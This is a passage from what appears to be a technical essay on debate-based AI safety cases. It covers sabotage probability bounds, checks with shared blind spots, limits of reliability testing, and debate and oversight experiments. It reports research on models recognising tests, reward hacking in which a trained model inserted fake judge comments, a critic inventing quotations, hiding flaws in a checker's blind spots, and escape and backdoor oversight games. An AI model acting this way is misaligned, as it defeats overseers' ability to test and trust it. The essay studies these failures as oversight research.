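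If the errors are independent, a Chernoff bound limits the probability of reaching 150. For an expected number m and a threshold of (1 + x)m, the bound is

(eˣ / (1 + x)^(1+x))ᵐ.

With m = 100 and x = 0.5, this is about 2·10⁻⁵. The exact binomial probability is lower still, at about 1.7·10⁻⁶.

If the developer knows only the average number of bad actions, Markov's inequality gives the best available bound. The probability of 150 or more bad actions is at most the expected number divided by the threshold, which is 100/150, or about 0.67. An agent could reach this limit by taking 150 bad actions in two runs out of three and none in the third, and its average error rate would still be 1%.

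Even less coordinated errors can cause trouble. The next table assumes that errors come in groups, as they might when one mistaken belief affects several consecutive actions. The groups are independent, and the average error rate is always 1%.

| Pattern of errors | Probability of at least 150 bad actions |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.00017% |
| Groups of 2 | 0.05% |
| Groups of 5 | 2% |
| Groups of 10 | 8% |
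| Any pattern | Up to 67% |

Groups of ten errors seem quite possible even for an honest agent, since one misread instruction or faulty piece of code could easily affect ten actions in a row. So a developer shouldn't use the figure that assumes independent errors without evidence that they are independent.

To guarantee a probability of at most 10⁻⁴ without assuming that errors are independent, the developer needs 10,000·ε/150 ≤ 10⁻⁴, or ε ≤ 1.5·10⁻⁶, which is almost 7,000 times smaller than 1%. Confirming such a low rate would take a very large number of tests, and in the prover-estimator theorem the required computation grows with 1/ε².

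The calculation is also sensitive to its other inputs. If sabotage takes 120 bad actions instead of 150, the independent probability rises to about 3%. Buhl and colleagues point out that this threshold could fall over time, because continued training may teach the agent more damaging actions. If there is a 10% chance that the true error rate is 2%, the overall probability is about 10%, since an agent with that rate would almost certainly take at least 150 bad actions.

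Runs must also stay separate. Two runs that work towards the same sabotage make 200 errors between them on average, and the probability that they make at least 150 is above 99.9%, even if the errors are independent. Resetting the data centre prevents the agent from leaving notes for the next run, unless it interferes with the reset. But every run uses copies of the same model, which might pursue the same plan without communicating.

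### Repeated checks and shared blind spots

The developer checks a finished paper more thoroughly. It trains a version of the model as a checker, has it debate the paper several times, and accepts the paper only if it passes every time. If each check misses a serious flaw 10% of the time and the checks are independent, the probability that ten checks all miss it is 10⁻¹⁰.

If all ten checks share a blind spot covering 1% of flaws, each can still miss 10% of flaws on average, but the probability that all ten miss a flaw is about 1%. This is 100 million times higher than if the checks missed flaws independently.

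| Number of checks | Independent | With a 1% shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.00% |

Almost all the benefit comes from the first three checks. Adding more checks also rejects more sound papers. If each check wrongly rejects 5% of sound papers, ten checks together reject 40% of them.

Shared blind spots are likely here, because the checker comes from the same model as the agent and learns from the same simulated judges. The 1% figure also depends on flaws occurring at random. An agent that knew about a shared blind spot could put every flaw there, and the checks would almost never catch them.

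Developers can plant flaws in papers and count how many get past all ten checks. This would reveal blind spots only for the kinds of flaw that people think to plant. Using a different model or method for some of the checks might make them less likely to miss the same flaws, much as aircraft engineers use different designs for backup systems.

### Adding up the doubts

The figure of 2·10⁻⁵ applies only if the earlier claims are true. The probability that at least one of them is false is at most the sum of their individual probabilities of being false.

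Suppose an assessor sees a 10% chance that training missed the equilibrium, a 5% chance that the judges are too unreliable, a 5% chance that the error rate drifts and a 2% chance that the threat model is wrong. These invented figures add up to 22%. If the problems are independent, the chance of at least one is about 20%. Adding 2·10⁻⁵ doesn't noticeably change either figure.

A model that missed the equilibrium might still be harmless, so a failed claim doesn't always lead to harm. If sabotage followed in one case out of 100, the 22% would contribute 0.22% to the probability of harm. But the developer would need evidence from outside the debate argument for that one in 100. Without it, four equal doubts would each have to be below 1 in 40,000 to keep the total under 10⁻⁴.

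Doubts of this kind also accumulate differently from random errors over many runs. If the independent calculation is right, the probability of sabotage in a year of 730 runs is at most about 1.5%. Whether training reached an equilibrium, however, is the same for every run, so a 10% doubt about it doesn't grow with the number of runs. If training didn't reach one, all 730 runs lack the protection.

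Buhl and colleagues suggest combining the debate argument with others, such as tests of the model's behaviour or studies of its internal workings. If two arguments each have a 20% chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 4%. A second argument that relies on the same simulated judges as the first would reduce the chance of failure much less.

### High-stakes settings

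In a high-stakes setting, one bad action may be enough to cause harm. With 10,000 actions and an error rate of 1%, at least one bad action is practically certain. Reducing that probability to 10⁻⁴ requires an error rate of 10⁻⁸. Independence between errors hardly helps, because the harm no longer depends on many errors coinciding. Retraining doesn't help either if the first mistake is irreversible. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the third and fourth claims fail in this setting.

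Buhl and colleagues hope to extend the method by having debaters assess possible actions before the agent carries one out. The agent could propose many actions and discard the bad ones. If each proposal independently had a 1% chance of being bad, ten proposals would all be bad with probability 10⁻²⁰, but a shared cause could make that probability far higher. They also hope that tools for detecting exploration hacking will help find situations in which a model would behave badly, and suggest that people may be less likely to overlook the most severe errors. They are far from confident in these ideas.

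The boundary between low and high stakes isn't always clear. Christiano warns that a situation could deteriorate through thousands of small decisions that people don't understand. The research agent's 10,000 actions may each be minor too, but accepting its paper could be a high-stakes decision if the paper describes how to make the next AI system safe.

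## How small an error rate can testing confirm?

If a model passes N independent tests without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/N. The research agent in the offline data centre needs a failure rate of at most 1.5·10⁻⁶ per action to keep the probability of sabotage below 1 in 10,000 per run, however its errors are grouped. Confirming that rate takes about two million outputs with trusted labels and no failures. A well-supported proof can reduce the number to tens of thousands, and extrapolation can estimate rates too low for a test to reveal. But all these methods can fail if the model behaves differently in tests, or if nobody can tell its bad outputs from its good ones.

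### The rule of three

Suppose each output fails with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that all N outputs pass is (1 − p)ᴺ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/N = 2.996/N ≈ 3/N.

If a system passes n tests without a failure, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate at about 3/n. For 100 tests the limit is 3%, and the exact figure is 2.95%. As *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains, a system with a failure rate above the limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing every test.

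Each failure during the test raises the number of outputs needed.

| Failures seen | 95% upper limit | Outputs needed for 1.5·10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/N | 2.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7/N | 3.2 million |
| 2 | 6.3/N | 4.2 million |
| 5 | 10.5/N | 7.0 million |

A model that meets the target can easily fail such a test. If its true failure rate is half the target, it has only a 22% chance of producing two million outputs without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, it needs a true failure rate of about 5·10⁻⁸, which is 1/28 of the target.

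A language model can generate two million outputs with fairly little compute, but people have to label them. At ten minutes per output, labeling them would take one expert about 167 years of full-time work. If the experts overlook half of the bad outputs at random, the test needs four million outputs. If they wrongly flag one good output in 10,000, they have to re-examine about 200 false alarms for every two million outputs.

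The outputs must be independent too, and actions within one run usually aren't. Suppose an agent takes 150 bad actions in one run out of every 10,000 to sabotage it, and none in the other runs. Its average rate is exactly 1.5·10⁻⁶ per action, but a test of two million actions covers only 200 runs and has a 98% chance of finding no bad actions. A tester who counted whole runs instead would need about 30,000 clean runs to confirm a sabotage rate below 1 in 10,000. At 12 hours per run, this would take 41 years in one data centre or five months in 100 of them.

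### What software engineers learned in 1993

Aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour led software engineers to ask whether anyone could show that a program met it. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered the best result a test can produce, which is no failures at all. For an observer with no earlier beliefs about the program, they calculated that after t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

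t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000. The observer would have to watch it run without failure for 10⁹ hours to expect a 50% chance of it surviving another 10⁹. By the same formula, after two million clean actions the research agent would have about a 22% chance of getting through a year of 730 runs without a bad action.

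A developer's past successes add only limited evidence that its next model will be safe. If a method has succeeded all n times it was used, and the observer started with no opinion about it, the expected probability of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten safe models in a row, the expected probability that the eleventh is safe would be 11/12, or about 92%. Littlewood and Strigini thought even this calculation was probably optimistic, because it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones.

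Butler and Finelli at NASA reached a similar conclusion the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for about 1.1 million years on average before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for the first failure would still be 114 years.

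They also examined whether engineers could extrapolate from the debugging record. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing.

AI developers have one advantage, which is that they can run thousands of identical copies of a system faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculated that a program acting only once a month could be tested to the aviation standard in 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second. But they warned that the tester also has to determine whether each answer is correct, which often takes much longer than running the program. For AI research, checking the answers is likely to take most of the effort.

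Using several programs doesn't avoid the problem. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had different programmers write 27 versions of one program, then ran the versions on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if they failed independently. Butler and Finelli point out that moderate testing can miss this dependence. If joint failures happen once per 10⁷ hours, as with the aircraft control channels that shared a cause of failure, a century of testing would probably reveal none.

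One practical response is to avoid depending on such low rates. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which assessors never assumed that safety-critical software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands. Any further safety had to come from separate mechanisms.

### Combining a proof with failure-free tests

Littlewood and Strigini concluded that short tests can support high confidence only if the assessor already has strong beliefs, and that those beliefs need a scientific basis. A proof could provide that basis. Bayesian inference is the usual way to combine a belief with test results, but it starts from a prior distribution, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate. An assessor can rarely justify so much detail. For example, they might have good reasons to be 90% confident in a proof's assumptions, but no idea how often the system would fail if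 the assumptions were false.

In 2011, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues introduced conservative Bayesian inference for this situation in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*. The assessor states only the beliefs they can justify, then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the worst result.

The number of tests needed can depend heavily on details of the prior that assessors fill in without evidence. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculated how many clean tests would give a 99% probability that the next 46 uses also succeed. With a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely, 4,602 tests are needed. They then kept only that prior's probabilities for three broad ranges of failure rates and assumed the worst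 case within each range. The number of tests rose to between about 39,000 and 47,000, depending on where they drew the boundaries.

#### A worked example

Suppose the agent answers yes-or-no questions, and the developer checks its answers with the doubly-efficient protocol for fixed judgement. That protocol never accepts a false claim if its assumptions hold, including that an honest debater attacks the claim. Suppose, for illustration, that an assessor is 90% confident that the assumptions hold and that the agent therefore makes no errors. If the assumptions don't hold, the error rate q could be anything.

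The developer now checks N outputs against trusted labels and finds no errors. The expected error rate for the next output is

0.1·q(1 − q)ᴺ / (0.9 + 0.1·(1 − q)ᴺ).

A large q would probably have produced an error already, and a tiny q adds little risk, so the worst value lies in between, at about 1.04/N. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) proved in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* that spreading the 10% doubt over several values of q can't make the result worse than putting it all on the worst value.

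At that value, the expected error rate is 0.039/N, which falls to 1.5·10⁻⁶ when N is about 26,000. An assessor who had no proof and treated all error rates as equally likely would need about 667,000 clean outputs to reach the same expected rate.

| Confidence in the proof's assumptions | Clean outputs needed | Worst-case chance of an error in the same number of further outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 186,000 | 17% |
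| 90% | 26,000 | 2.6% |
| 99% | 2,500 | 0.25% |

The expected rate is the right quantity for the sabotage calculation, because Markov's inequality uses the expected number of bad actions. A regulator might instead ask for 95% confidence that the rate is below 1.5·10⁻⁶. Starting from the same 90% belief, reaching that confidence would take about 500,000 clean outputs. The worst case for this question is an error rate just above the limit, which is hard to detect but not much more dangerous than a rate just below it. Salako and Muhammad emphasise that a prior can be conservative for one claim but not for another.

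A proof may also establish only that the error rate is low. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) reviews a theorem under which an assessor who is already 90% confident that the rate is at most 10⁻⁷ would need about 534,000 error-free outputs to satisfy that regulator.

One weakness of the example is that a single confirmed error would show that the assumptions were false. The assessor has said nothing about the error rate in that case, so the worst-case probability of surviving further use falls to zero, and no number of later successes can raise it. To avoid this, the assessor needs a justified belief about how high the error rate could be if the proof fails.

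Second, the calculation assumes independent tests. Salako and Zhao studied assessors who suspect that failures may come in clusters. If the assessor starts with too little confidence, further failure-free tests eventually lower it, because a system with rare, long bursts of failure would also usually produce a long run of successes.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A test that records only pass or fail discards useful information. Two queries might both get harmless answers, even though one had almost no chance of a harmful answer and the other had a 5% chance. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to forecast behaviour that never appears in a test. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a randomly sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour.

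Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has one in 10,000. Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, to predict the next records. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. They assume that for large n

−ln Q(n) = C·n^(−β),

where C and β are constants fitted to the ten riskiest queries. In this example, −ln Q falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of two thirds, when n grows tenfold. Applying that factor twice more gives about 0.2% for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000.

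In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They measured the probability that versions of Claude would give a particular harmful answer to each query, then used a small sample of queries to predict the highest probability in a larger one. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72% were that close, and the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores underestimated the risk 72% of the time.

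Another experiment is closer to the sabotage problem. Jones and colleagues gave a model various system prompts, the standing instructions developers use to adapt it to a job, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. They forecast how often a prompt would lead the model to choose a misaligned answer, using samples in which no prompt had done so. Their forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method.

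These forecasts are impressive, but they aren't upper limits. If a forecast of 1.5·10⁻⁶ is too low by a factor of ten, the true rate is 1.5·10⁻⁵, and the method doesn't yet give a confidence level. Jones and colleagues tested it over at most three orders of magnitude, with test and deployment queries from the same source.

Measuring the probabilities can also take a lot of compute. The model can calculate the probability of one fixed answer in a single pass, but harmful advice comes in many forms. To measure its probability more realistically, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries, at least a million in total, and searched them for a keyword. This method wouldn't work for false conclusions in research papers, because no keyword identifies them.

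### Estimating rare outputs from inside the model

A developer who can inspect a model's internal calculations may be able to estimate the probability of an event without ever seeing it. Wu and Hilton (2024) tested this in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* by estimating how often small language models would output a particular next token when given random inputs from a precisely defined source. The probabilities lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They ran about four billion random inputs to find the true values, but limited each estimation method to about 65,000. If the token never appeared in that many random inputs, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 4.6·10⁻⁵, which is higher than any of the probabilities being estimated.

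One approach was importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the rare token, samples them more often than they normally occur, and corrects for the oversampling. Suppose a group of inputs produces the token 1% of the time and is sampled a million times more often than it would normally occur. Each appearance of the token then counts as only a millionth, so the group adds 10⁻⁸ to the estimate. If the search misses another such group, the estimate will probably be too low.

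The other approach uses the model's activations, the internal numbers from which it calculates its output. One version splits each activation into a part that favours the rare token and a remainder, then combines parts from different inputs. About 65,000 inputs give more than four billion combinations. Some combinations may produce the token even if none of the original inputs did.

Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolating from activations, and that both did better than ordinary sampling. Recombination can be misleading if the two parts depend on each other. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) explains that the method removes correlations but not every kind of dependence. For example, if x is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then x and x² are uncorrelated, even though x determines x². Mixing values from different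 inputs could pair x = 0 with x² = 1, which is impossible.

In a 2025 progress update, the Alignment Research Center described the more basic goal of estimating a network's average behaviour from its weights as accurately as random sampling does with the same computing power. If this works for large models, it could help with training as well as testing. Wu and Hilton point out that minimising an estimated probability generalises adversarial training, in which developers search for failures and train the model to avoid them. An estimate could still guide training after the search stops finding failures.

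This is not yet close to a method for debate safety cases. A particular next token is easy to define and recognise, but sabotage may take thousands of steps. A deployed agent's inputs also don't come from a precisely defined source.

### What makes a clean test misleading?

Littlewood and Strigini warned that a program's reliability always depends on where people use it. A developer can allow for a change in the inputs if its size can be limited. If no input is more than ten times as common in deployment as in the test, the failure rate can rise at most tenfold, so the developer would need 20 million clean outputs instead of two million. But no such limit applies to an entirely new kind of input or to an attacker who searches for the model's weaknesses.

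A model that recognises tests is a more serious problem. Suppose it recognises 99% of tests and behaves well in those. Only 20,000 of the two million tests then show how it would behave in deployment, so the rule of three gives a limit of 1.5·10⁻⁴, a hundred times the target. If the model misbehaves only when it is certain that it isn't in a test, even those 20,000 may not show how it would behave in deployment.

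Language models can already recognise many tests. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Anthropic reported the same year that in about 13% of transcripts from an automated behaviour audit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with this suspicion, some kinds of misaligned behaviour became more common. Newer models have since replaced those in both studies and may recognise tests better.

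Developers can make tests more realistic by using records of past deployments, as Jones and colleagues suggest for ordinary queries. This is harder for a research agent, because an opportunity to sabotage a project may have to be real to be convincing.

The most basic difficulty is labeling test outputs as right or wrong, since developers want to use debate on questions without known answers. If they used debate verdicts as labels, a mistake shared by the judges would count as a success. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the judges have a blind spot that makes them accept a wrong output in one of every 100 cases. This possibility alone adds 10⁻⁴ to the expected error rate, nearly 70 times the target, and testing more outputs with the same judges would not reduce it.

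## What have experiments with debate measured?

Most experiments with debate have measured how often a judge picks the right answer after reading one. In the latest studies, judges' error rates ranged from about 10% for a strong language model to 42% for people judging unfamiliar topics. Researchers at Google DeepMind have trained a model through debate, and at its best it got a quarter of its maths problems wrong. None of these experiments measured K or ρ, the sensitivities that largely determine the resources the theorems require, or reported how far from an equilibrium training stopped.

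### Early experiments

Early researchers mostly used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. The debaters could read the passage, while the judge usually saw only what they quoted. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people debated each other and judges chose the correct answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% under consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither a debate nor the passage the questions were about.

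Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, added mathematics, coding and logic problems, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer these problems alone. Part of the gain on QuALITY therefore probably came from debaters showing judges text they couldn't otherwise read. Someone checking an AI-written paper can usually read all of it but may still miss a flaw, so the results without hidden text are more relevant to a safety case.

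In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) used QuALITY again and trained the debaters to win through self-play. They reported the first evidence that such training improves judges' accuracy, with a gain of about four percentage points.

### How often are judges wrong?

For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technical topics that few people know much about. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another argued for a false one, each in three turns of up to 100 words. About half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised the share who chose the true statement from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy made no clear difference.

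Guessing would give 50%, so people still did only a little better than chance. Carro and colleagues also asked some judges about a related claim that the debate hadn't covered. Accuracy on these claims rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. Carro and colleagues describe this as a benefit that transfers, but they report a p-value of 1.0, so the rise could easily be due to chance.

People did better in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, where Rahman and colleagues (2025) studied claims about COVID-19. Human judges were right 70.1% of the time with debate. Language models that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time. Their higher accuracy means the imitations didn't reproduce the human judgement that the theorems treat as an oracle.

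Results for ordinary language-model judges vary a lot. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading debates. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be due to chance.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* offers a possible explanation for such differences. It tested five pairs of models on coding and logic problems, with the weaker model in each pair judging the stronger one's answers. Adding a critic reduced the share of wrong answers the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points in three pairs and made no difference in the other two. Debate seemed to help only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them.

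Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could test both conditions before relying on a judge. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) later added mathematics problems and concluded that the judge also needs a minimum level of ability.

Shared mistakes also limit how much a panel of judges can improve on a single judge. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models that grade answers without hearing a debate. The best single judge was wrong 10.45% of the time, and the best panel of three was wrong 10.39% of the time. If three judges as accurate as the best one made independent mistakes, their majority vote would be wrong 3% of the time.

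Weighted voting raised the accuracy of Carro and colleagues' human judges from 45.8% to 65.3%, but it didn't significantly help language models. When similar judges discussed their answers, those in a correct minority gave way more often than those in an incorrect one. The pattern reversed in more diverse panels.

All these error rates are for whole debates. The theorems depend on how often judges are wrong about a single final subclaim, which should be easier to judge than a whole debate. None of the experiments measured that rate.

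### Does the truth have an advantage?

When one debater must defend a true answer and the other a false one, the judge's accuracy equals the true side's win rate. With Carro and colleagues' human judges, the true side won 57.6% of the time and the false side 42.4%, a margin of about 15 percentage points. With Khan and colleagues' judges, the margin was 76 points.

For training to work, this advantage must persist when debaters look for ways to win. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) proposes comparing oversight methods by how much they favour truth-telling over deception. That seems a better test than accuracy alone, since a judge can be accurate when debaters haven't yet learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

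Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested some of these weaknesses in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They generated 68 debates about detective stories. In each debate, one side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of them, one side used a manipulative style, such as extra length, jargon, logical fallacies, or repeated emphasis on information from its opening. The facts of the story stayed the same.

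Among 369 people who each judged one debate, these styles moved verdicts towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). They could help either side, right or wrong. If an honest debater normally won 60% of the time, a shift of this size towards the opponent would reduce that to about 51%.

Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six language models and moved none the other way, so the 8.6 points may overstate the effect of a typical attempt. But nobody trained the debaters against human judges, and such training might produce stronger tricks. The two sides also never used these styles at the same time, as they probably would in self-play. The estimates for the individual styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant.

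*Confirmation bias* (2025) also points out the risk that people may defer to an AI system because they think it knows more than they do. But in debate both sides are AI systems, so deference alone doesn't favour either.

### Training a model through debate

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative training experiment so far. The researchers trained a model similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style maths problems. The model solved each problem in the role of Alice, then criticised the solution in the role of Bob, using at most 100 words. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then decided whether Alice's answer was right. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

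They compared debate with two other ways of training the same model.

| Training method | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone, no critic | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| Rewards based on the true answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the true answers. More importantly, without a critic, Alice's accuracy later fell while her rewards kept rising, because she learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained fake comments from the judge or Bob. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, Alice didn't develop these tricks, and her accuracy stayed near its peak.

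Developers couldn't measure accuracy like this on questions without known answers, so they wouldn't know when to stop training. A method whose accuracy stays near its peak as training continues therefore has an advantage beyond the gain of two percentage points.

Kenton and colleagues also instructed Alice to give wrong answers. Training overcame the instruction, and Alice's accuracy peaked at a similar level. They call this a mild test, because a model that had learned to deceive might behave differently from one told to deceive.

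Bob was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but he got more reward for attacking them and learned to quibble about the wording of problems. Against a deliberately weakened judge, he invented quotations and claimed that Alice had misread the question. In early experiments without a word limit, he won almost every debate by writing at great length. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training leads players to exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict them. But a 100-word limit may also prevent Bob from explaining a subtle mistake.

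In another test, Bob trained on the true answers and learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones accurately. When his reward instead depended on convincing the judge of the truth, he improved only slowly. Bob could recognise the truth much better than he could convey it, which is a problem for any argument that assumes an honest debater will win.

In a similar experiment, Wells and colleagues (2026) also improved a model's accuracy in maths, but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues point out that this model had nearly mastered its problems before training and that Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning. The two results suggest that small changes in the setup can determine whether debate training improves or worsens the judge's verdicts.

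### How close did training come to equilibrium?

In self-play, the win rate can stay steady even if both players are changing, so Kenton and colleagues matched each version of Alice against versions of Bob from slightly earlier and slightly later in training. Bob seemed to stop improving after about 25% of training and Alice after about 40%, and the players didn't cycle between strategies.

This comes closest to measuring the distance from equilibrium, but the KataGo example shows that training can level off far from equilibrium. Getting a precise enough measurement is also difficult. For nine rounds of the two-of-five rule, the prover-estimator theorem requires closeness to within 0.001, and measuring a win rate with a typical error that small takes 250,000 debates when the two sides win about equally often.

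Getting closer to equilibrium isn't always an improvement, either. The theorems assume a reliable judge, but the judge in this experiment favored long critiques. Without the word limit, more training would probably have made Bob better at exploiting that bias.

### Testing prover-estimator debate

Guan and Hou describe their experiment as the first complete test of prover-estimator debate with trained models. They used questions from QuALITY and language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and a stronger model decided the final subclaims. Training rewarded Bob for accurate probabilities and Alice for finding his mistakes.

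Neither Alice nor Bob learned much. With the smallest model, Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%. Alice's average reward was negative or near zero, and training hardly changed her behaviour. In a sample debate, her subclaims had little to do with the original claim, and Bob's estimates were all close to 50%.

Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and what models can learn from this kind of training, and argue that the models' size isn't the whole explanation. That conclusion seems too strong, since their largest model trained for only 120 rounds. Alice also barely changed during training, so the experiment is little evidence of what a competent Alice would do. Guan and Hou don't claim to have refuted the protocol, and they didn't test obfuscated arguments. The experiment does show that a model has to be fairly capable before it can break a claim into useful subclaims.

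### Sensitivity and depth

The stability parameter ρ only makes sense when the subclaims determine the claim, and in Guan and Hou's debates they often didn't. Li and colleagues show that ρ is equivalent to fractional block sensitivity, an established measure of how easily changes to a function's inputs can reverse its output. With better subclaims, researchers could measure ρ by having a model break down a few hundred questions with known answers, then calculating ρ for each step.

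They could also find a lower limit for K. If reversing a random 1% of the human judgements in a computation moved the probability of a final yes by three percentage points, K would be at least 3. It might be far higher, because an opponent could choose which judgements to change.

Usable depth is harder to assess because the experiments use a different kind of round. In the theorems, each round moves to a smaller subclaim, whereas in most experiments the debaters keep arguing about the same claim. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that further rebuttals after the opening arguments made no measurable difference. Kenton and colleagues found that letting Alice reply to Bob helped a weakened judge but not the standard one. Neither result shows whether models could get through 20 levels of subclaims without losing track of the original question.

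### Scaling laws for oversight

A scaling law is a curve, fitted to data, that relates a system's performance to its size or ability. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, fitted such curves to games in which one model oversees another. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseer has a rating of E_G and its opponent E_H, the overseer wins with probability

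p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

At equal ratings this is 50%, and an overseer 400 points behind wins one game in 11.

Engels and colleagues gave each model separate ratings for overseeing and for evading oversight, and compared both with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the answer they prefer. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model was capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line, and level off once the model had mastered the game.

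| Game | Overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after two models argue | Judges improve; debaters barely change | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden flaw in a program | Both sides improve, attackers faster | 10.0% |
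| Wargames | Stop an AI system escaping in a simulation | Overseers improve; the escaping system barely changes | 9.4% |

The estimate for debate is only 1.7 percentage points better than guessing, which would be right half the time, although debate looks much better than the others.

The figures in the last column allow for oversight in stages, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Suppose an overseer has an even chance against a target whose general rating is 400 points higher, and ratings in the game rise one for one with general ratings. With an intermediate model halfway between them, each stage succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With three equal stages, all succeed only 56% of the time, because every stage adds a chance of failure. The calculation assumes that a model is completely trustworthy once it has been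 overseen successfully.

Engels and colleagues tested models with general ratings from 1103 to 1377, a range of 274 points, so even a gap of 400 points is an extrapolation that assumes the lines stay straight. In a simple counting game they used to check their method, performance levelled off once models found the perfect strategy. The slope also depends on the questions. Judges improved with general ability on three sets of debate questions but hardly at all on a fourth, and each set had only 20 questions.

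The slope for Backdoor Code may not last either. More capable models wrote more working backdoors but did not hide them any better. Once every model can write a working backdoor, greater ability might no longer give attackers an advantage.

Engels and colleagues also show how such estimates could be used to calculate long-term risk. If oversight of each new generation of AI has an independent 1% chance of failing, and one failure means permanent loss of control, the chance of keeping control falls to one half after 69 generations. With the 51.7% success rate for debate, it falls to about one half after the first generation.

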